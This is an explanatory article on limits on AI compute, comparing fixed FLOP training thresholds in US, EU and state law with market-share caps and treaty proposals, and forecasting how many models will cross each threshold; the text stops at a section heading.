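# Fixed FLOP thresholds and market-share caps as limits on AI compute

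## What the two kinds of limit count

Limits on AI compute (computing power) either determine which AI developers a law covers, based on the compute they use, or cap how much compute one developer may control. Developers make a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and the models that took the most calculation are usually the most capable. Lawmakers can count calculations and chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is.

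The two most discussed limits on AI compute measure different things. A fixed threshold applies to the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer whose model passes the threshold, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in the 2023 US executive order on AI or 10^25 in the EU AI Act, takes on legal duties. A share cap applies to the computing hardware an actor holds, and limits it to a percentage of the world's AI compute. One proposal sets the cap at 5%.

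### Work done and hardware held

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit a large body of data, and the model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a whole data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

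A developer can estimate training compute from the plan for the model. The usual approximation is six operations per active parameter per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an engineering account of a recent training run, uses this rule and leaves out one part of the calculation that came to about 2% of the total. A model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

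There is less agreement about what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on bulk data. When they wrote, fine-tuning and other later work usually added about 1%, and downstream developers do such work so often that recounting each time would be impractical. A recital of the EU AI Act instead suggests a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

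Training compute is counted for a single model, while a compute stock is the total performance of the AI chips that a company, a country or the world holds on a given date. Because chips differ in speed, the research group Epoch AI expresses stocks in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ noticeably from these rated speeds.

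According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of those were running. The total sold is now well above 20 million. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

### From operations to chips

A limit such as 10^26 operations can be converted into chips and days, because the number of operations a chip performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15, according to the Nvidia figure cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data. Training runs never reach the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports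 that Meta got 38% to 43% of peak speed when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40% is a reasonable round figure.

- Useful speed of one chip: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
- Time for 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- Chips needed to finish in 100 days (2,400 hours): roughly 29,000.

The 40% is an assumption. The much smaller run in *Deep Ignorance*, on 128 H100s, reached 56%, and at that rate about 21,000 chips would be enough instead of 29,000. The Beam run managed only 21%, on Nvidia's newer B300. Because the B300's peak is 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, each chip still delivered 4.7 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a little more than an H100 at 40%, though by peak speed a B300 counts as more than two H100s. The number format also matters. Halving the precision of the arithmetic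 roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a run in 8-bit arithmetic could finish in close to half the time. Estimates of what a fleet can train can therefore be off by a factor of about two, even when everyone agrees on how many chips it has.

At the same 40% utilisation, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours. American officials chose that number of operations to mark out an exceptional training run. Nobody could really run all the chips as one machine, since they sit in data centres around the world under many owners. An owner with 5% of them, a million chips, would need just under three days.

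A rule on training compute does not limit the number of chips a company can own. Suppose a law forbids training any model with more than 10^26 operations but does not restrict chips. The owner of a million chips could train a model just under the limit every three days, more than 120 a year, or use the whole fleet for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Much of the work that real fleets do does not count toward any model's training total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. It also estimates that in 2024 most of the research and development compute went to experiments and a smaller share to final training runs.

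A cap on each owner's share of the stock of AI compute does just as little to limit training compute. If a law capped every owner at 5% of the world total but set no limit on models, an owner at the cap would have a million chips. Using all of them for 100 days, that owner could train a single model with about 3.5 × 10^27 operations, which is about 35 times the American threshold. This maximum would rise as the world total grows.

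"Hold" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either own or use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Much of the compute Google owns, meanwhile, is not available to its own AI lab, Google DeepMind. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute but owned very little of it, so it would have exceeded a 5% cap on use but not a 5% cap on ownership.

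### Fixed or relative, trigger or ceiling

Besides deciding what a limit counts, its designers make two independent choices. They can set the line at a fixed number, which changes only when someone amends it, or tie it to a quantity that changes by itself. They can also make the line a trigger, where crossing it is lawful but brings duties such as reporting or testing, or a ceiling, where crossing it is unlawful.

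| | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Train no model with more than 10^27 operations |
| **Relative** | Report any model that took more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date | Hold no more than 5% of the world's AI compute |

The American and European thresholds are fixed amounts of compute that trigger duties. In the EU, a developer may train any number of models with more than 10^25 operations, provided it notifies the European Commission, evaluates each model and meets the other duties.

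People who propose fixed ceilings want to stop some kinds of AI development outright. *Keep the Future Human* argues for a rate limit and a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines tamper-proof FLOP caps with caps on chip production.

A relative trigger moves with the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day. If the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations, a trigger set at one tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, and it rises to 10^26 once someone trains with 10^27. Officials have already defined the frontier in this moving way, though without numbers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a 2023 definition from the British government compared systems with "today's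 most advanced models" and that the 2024 version dropped "today's", so that the class of frontier systems moved with the technology.

The 5% cap is a relative ceiling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security controls inside AI chips, describes relative ceilings for states, called "balance of power guarantees". One version, which the paper rates as relatively feasible, would stop a state from scaling up its inputs to AI faster than its competitors. Keeping capabilities themselves level would be more robust but much harder, because it would require capability tests that a determined cheater could not fool.

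A rule can count the computation used in a training run or the hardware a company holds, whether its limit is fixed or relative and whether crossing that limit triggers a duty or is prohibited. The US executive order, for example, also required reporting of computing clusters above a certain speed, which Heim and Koessler describe as a threshold on the mere possession of hardware. That threshold was a fixed trigger, like the order's 10^26 line for training runs, but it applied to a stock of hardware. The 10^26 line and a 5% market-share cap differ in all three ways, so if one works better, any of the three differences could be the reason.

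A percentage limit can apply to a share of the world's compute or to a share of a company's own. Google, for example, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Only the first figure measures Google's size relative to other owners. A limit on a share of the world total restrains how large an owner can grow relative to others, while a limit on a share of a company's own compute restrains where the company puts its chips or what it does with them. Under the second kind of limit, a company that doubles its fleet also doubles its allowance. The US chip export rule of 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework, used limits of this second kind. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a rule that dictated where chips could go, who could import them, and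 how many.

### What the limits are for, and why they use compute

Some limits are meant to identify risky models. Heim and Koessler make the standard case for using training compute this way. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to make it more capable, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These relationships are all loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want it to serve only as an initial filter. A model that exceeds the threshold should face light requirements, such as notification and closer examination. Tests of the model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs.

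Other limits are meant to prevent concentrated power. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) warned that access to compute expands the economic and political power of the firms that have it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

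The training total of any single model is almost irrelevant to this second purpose, because a company can dominate the market for compute without training a record-breaking model. Market share is an equally poor way to identify risky models, because an owner with 1% of the 2025 stock of compute, far below any cap under discussion, could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks.

Compute is a practical measure for regulators. It is a single number that they can calculate from a model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, because they plan such expensive runs closely, so duties such as securing the model against theft can apply during training. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing the data or the design. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to game, because using less of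 it with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a FLOP threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 FLOP run $7 million, with H100s renting at an optimistic $1.80 an hour. At that rate, the 69 million chip-hours calculated above would cost about $125 million, so they must be assuming that each chip-hour yields more useful work.

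The case for controlling chips rests more on the hardware itself. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that large clusters are hard to hide and suppliers can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Chip production also depends on few companies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory they use, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

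*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls compute a useful point of control for now, but warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce how much of it a dangerous system needs. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models are dangerous at low compute, and that careless controls could themselves centralise power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that because hardware is easy to meter and withhold, a few companies can keep it to themselves as easily as a regulator can control it.

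## The fixed lines in law and in treaty proposals

The main legal thresholds for training compute are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. The laws attach duties to models above these thresholds but don't cap compute. Fixed caps exist only in proposals, mostly draft treaties meant to prevent AI that people could not control, and most of these caps are lower than the thresholds already in law.

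### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). Companies building or planning a "dual-use foundation model", a broad model that might also threaten national security, had to report their training plans, how they protected the work from theft, and who held the finished model's parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

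The order left the technical definitions to the Commerce Department and supplied three numbers to use in the meantime:

- 10^26 operations for training a model of any kind.
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, counted at its theoretical maximum, if the machines sat in one data centre and networking of more than 100 gigabits a second joined them.

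The first two lines were measured in "integer or floating-point operations". Without the word "integer", a developer could have escaped the count by switching to whole-number arithmetic, which chips can also use for AI. The biological line was a thousand times lower than the general one, and 1,000 H100s would cross it in about three days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The order did not specify a number format, so half as many would reach it in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations, enough for a reportable training run, in about 29 days. The order covered these clusters whether or not anyone used them for such a run. It also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models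 with more than 10^26 operations on clusters of this size.

None of this is in force. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on a classified test of hacking ability instead of compute. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence.

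### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, explains that the developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Unless it succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

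The Act's recital includes synthetic data generation in the compute total, so a developer that uses one large model to write training text for another may have to count the compute used to generate that text as well as the compute used for training.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added two more figures. One is 10^23 operations, which the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. By the six-operations rule, training a model with a billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly that many operations. Developers of such models have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy.

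The other figure, one third, applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the legal provider of the modified model if its changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means changes that used more than 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses about 1% of the original training compute, well below the limit. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

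### The American states and the federal drafts

In September 2025, California became the first state to enact such a threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Unlike the European recital, the definition does not mention synthetic data.

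SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. A developer above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

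Legislators narrowed the bill before enacting it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute in training, so a start-up that fine-tunes a model on which another company spent 10^26 operations does not appear to qualify. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a numerical threshold for fine-tuning, as the EU later did. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made it a new covered model.

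New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test from California's law but now uses the same one. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, drops the cost test and the language on distillation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that maximum penalties fell to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for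 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's cap is $1 million per violation.

Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which the Center for Data Innovation describes as matching California's definition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put the same 10^26 threshold into federal law.

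*Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) describes another federal proposal, a December 2026 framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal that would stop one company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to choose between them. This separation needs no compute threshold. The framework would also require federal charters and safety tests, but it is not clear whether a compute threshold would decide which companies need a charter.

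### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act bases its FLOP threshold on a measured level of danger, but the dates suggest how officials chose the thresholds.

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, no model on the market had reached its threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of that year, used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. European negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023 with a threshold of 10^25, about half of GPT-4's total. The two thresholds differ tenfold probably because the governments wanted to reach different models. The Americans wanted early notice of the next generation, so a threshold above every existing model was enough, while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on the most capable models already on sale.

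American states then kept the order's 10^26 threshold, even though it was no longer above all existing models, as originally intended. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. The threshold seems to appeal to the states because everyone already knows it and a company can comply with several laws using one calculation.

The Center for Data Innovation writes that there is "no strong technical basis" for these definitions. That is hard to dispute as a description of how officials chose the numbers, but it would have been difficult for them to do better. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate training compute to a model's performance, predict its average error on text but not whether it can help someone make a weapon. Particular skills can also appear abruptly and at different scales. *The role of compute thresholds for AI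 governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and the scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Other skills have jumped at other points. Some researchers think that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but even if they are right, there is no single amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

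A rough compute threshold can identify the largest developers of the day, but it is a much weaker basis for a ban. California's legislators used 10^26 FLOP for the first purpose in SB 53, and they acknowledged in the bill's text that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Fixed ceilings proposed as bans

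In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements made since 2023 and found that these generally set lower thresholds than the laws do. Their thresholds for international oversight range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Some proposals also include a ban, while others are limited to oversight, such as one by Robert Trager and colleagues that would have an international body certify countries' regulation of models above 10^24 operations.

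| Proposal | Duties begin above | Ban begins above | Who may go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | Nobody, until an international agency can show that it is safe |
| Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, 2023 | – | 10^23 | A joint international laboratory, up to 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 | Specific exemptions, for example in medicine |
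| Anthony Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Nobody |

No government has adopted any of these proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) contains the earliest full treaty text with a 10^24 ban. It would require states to prohibit the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 operations, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Since developers now train mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, a literal reading would exclude most of their training operations.

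*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives the reasons for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The model behind ChatGPT took about that much compute to train, and most AI development needs far less. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had estimated in 1998 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain by the 2020s. GPT-4, which had used about twenty times the proposed limit, had scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, and the heads of some AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years. These are reasons to worry about larger models, but they do not favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

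The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with three limits on training:

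- Above 10^22 operations, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^23, nobody may do further training on a finished model. This includes any model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model at all without a specific exemption.

The middle limit deals with models that already exist. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Although governments could not stop people from using downloaded copies, they could stop anyone from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

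MIRI's counting rule is stricter than any in law. A developer must count the operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore does not lower the count, and each 32-bit operation should count as more than one. The definition of a training run also includes large searches for better training settings if they update a model's parameters.

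A limit on chips supports the limits on training. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, they would need about 18 days and five years. On either assumption, hidden training could easily reach the first threshold of 10^22 but would take years to reach the ban at 10^24.

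MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the 10^24 figure is uncertain, because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI does not regard today's frontier models as dangerous in the relevant sense, and it sets the threshold well below the compute used to train them as a safety margin. Part of that margin accounts for the one to two years MIRI imagined would pass before the agreement took effect. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations on the day the ban began would be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI was writing. MIRI thinks the compute needed is actually falling faster than that.

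Anthony Aguirre's ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations. When he proposed it in 2025, no AI system had used that much. His ceiling is higher because his aim is narrower: he wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that only a very low cap would be likely to stop human-level AI that is merely disruptive, and he relies on strict legal liability and licences for that instead.

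Aguirre would also bar any AI system, counting all its connected models together, from using more than 10^20 FLOP/s to produce its outputs. Biden's order used the same figure for clusters, but applied it to the hardware's capacity, whatever the hardware was doing. Reporting would start at 10^25 operations or 10^18 FLOP/s. For both the cap and the reporting threshold, the total number of operations is 10^7 times the speed per second, so a system running constantly at either speed would reach the matching total in about 116 days.

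### What a wrong number costs

Suppose a hospital group wants a harmless model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Under the EU's trigger, the developer has to notify the Commission and then either contest the presumption or pay for evaluations and security. The Center for Data Innovation calls this kind of burden a "compliance tax". It can be heavy for a small company, but the hospitals still get their model. Under MIRI's ceiling, they get it only if the coalition grants an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto. MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table".

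A threshold can also be too high. Suppose a dangerous model needs only 5 × 10^23 operations. It would fall below all the triggers in law and below MIRI's proposed ban, although MIRI's inspectors would see the training run if it took place on declared chips. It is less obvious that the ceiling does worse here, since the model gets built under either rule, but more depends on setting the ceiling correctly. If a trigger misses the model, the public loses a set of reports and tests, and other laws still apply. A ceiling that misses it fails at its only purpose, after the world has given up a great deal to have it. MIRI describes adopting its thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 operations, with the methods that existed before the agreement, are too few for a superintelligence.

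It is also harder to discover that a limit was set at the wrong level when the limit is a ceiling. Developers who cross a trigger submit evaluations, and if models just above the line keep proving harmless, officials have evidence for raising it. Under a ceiling, no one can lawfully train the models that would show it was too strict. MIRI's monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is a partial remedy, because inspectors could test the models in it and ask for a lower ceiling if those models began to look dangerous, but the band would give them little evidence for a higher one.

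Enforcement makes a badly chosen threshold more harmful. A developer that breaks California's law risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Scher and colleagues would treat any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and would respond with sanctions at first and disrupt the project if necessary. If the limit is too low, a government could sabotage another country's data centre over a model that was never dangerous.

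## How a fixed line goes out of date

Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date, because the number stays the same while chips, budgets and training methods change. As computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, more models pass the threshold every year, including many that are far from the most advanced. Meanwhile, better methods allow developers to build powerful models without reaching it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but also more of the powerful ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

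### The falling price of a fixed number of operations

The price of a training run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number that a dollar buys. At the H100 rent and 40% utilisation used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. If operations per dollar grow by a factor g each year, then:

cost after t years = cost today ÷ g^t

Successive Nvidia chips give a rough idea of g. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 3.2-fold between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, or about 78% a year. It rose 2.3-fold between the H100 and the B300 of 2025, or closer to 30% a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which the performance of the average AI chip rises by 65% a year. The table applies yearly gains of 30% and 65% to a 10^26 run.

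| | Gain of 30% a year | Gain of 65% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $125 million | $125 million |
| After 3 years | $57 million | $28 million |
| After 5 years | $34 million | $10 million |
| Time for a tenfold fall | about 9 years | under 5 years |

After a tenfold fall, a 10^26 run would cost what a 10^25 run costs now, about $12.5 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise.

The rate in the 65% column is probably too high. Both rates are gains per chip, and newer chips cost more, so computing per dollar improves more slowly. Real training runs also fall short of the rated speeds. In the Beam run described earlier, each B300 did less than a fifth more useful work than an H100 at 40% utilisation. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, however, can nearly double the operations a dollar buys.

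Cheaper chips account for the smaller part of the growth in compute. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has grown four to five times a year over the past decade. If chips improve by 30% to 65% a year, the remaining growth, a factor of 2.4 to 3.8 a year, must come from developers using more chips or running them for longer. Even if chips stopped improving, models would keep crossing fixed thresholds for as long as investors kept paying for bigger runs.

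### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They began with Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. They fitted their forecast to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because models are added to the database some months after release.

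The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI. The database suggested that this total was growing by a factor of 6.3 a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply suggested 3.4. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for a weighted average of about 4.1. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses.

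They next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past data, a class of models ten times larger than another received about ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 operations, accounted for 90% of all the training compute in the database. Kumar and Manning assumed this pattern would continue. The largest run's share of each year's training compute has varied widely, so they drew it at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%. They then filled each size class with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times.

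The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last row counts only models released in that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
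| Above 10^27, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

In the median projection, developers release about 22 new models above the EU threshold in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, or nearly one a week. The yearly additions keep growing, although the percentage growth slows from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover about 15 new models every year.

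That last row is stable partly because of the method. Kumar and Manning assume that the distribution of model sizes relative to each year's largest model stays the same, so the projected number of models near the top changes little. The historical counts are better evidence. In the database, 7 models released in 2020 were within a factor of ten of the largest, followed by 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. The count varies a good deal but shows no steady rise. Over the same years, the total number of models above 10^23 operations rose from 2 to 54.

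Kumar and Manning also checked their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to those same years and some of the intervals are very wide.

Epoch AI's later counts are a fairer test, though they cover a short period. It had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 23. In April 2025 it counted about 30, including six from the previous two months and two above 10^26. If developers had kept releasing three a month, there would have been about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast of 45 but well inside the forecast interval. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast stops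 earlier, but its yearly additions above 10^26 reach 34 by 2028, so the two forecasts show roughly similar growth.

None of these figures is a count of the models a regulator will have to supervise. The EU does not regulate a model that a Chinese company offers only in China, and some developers may keep a model just under a threshold to avoid the duties. But the database leaves out obscure models, and companies that modify someone else's model can acquire duties of their own. Kumar and Manning warn that their medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

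Whether the growing number of models above the threshold is a fault depends on what makes a model risky. If a model with a certain ability is dangerous even when better models exist, the hundredth model above 10^25 FLOP deserves as much attention as the first, and probably more, because developers now get more out of the same compute. If the danger comes mainly from abilities that nobody has studied or prepared for, only the models near the frontier matter, and a fixed threshold wastes more of the regulator's time every year. Kumar and Manning raise this question but do not answer it.

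### Powerful models below the line

Algorithmic efficiency is the technical name for how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs, cleaner data or better training settings. If the compute needed falls by a factor a each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ a^t

MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year. Biden's officials set their threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. At that rate, a developer three years later could match a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^24, which is a twenty-seventh of the American threshold and less than half of the EU's.

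Cheaper chips multiply these savings. If chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3.9 (3 × 1.3) a year, and what cost $125 million in 2023 costs about $2 million in 2026. The threefold rate is unreliable as an exact figure because it averages many kinds of improvement, some of which work only in large models. Even at half that rate in logarithmic terms, or about 1.7 times a year, the compute needed would have fallen fivefold over the three years.

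Officials could lower the threshold from time to time, but Epoch AI argues in a 2025 essay, written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, that a change in how developers make models is the harder problem. When European officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers now get much of the improvement from other steps. Some of these steps use few operations for the gain they bring, and others use operations that the laws do not count.

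#### Reasoning training

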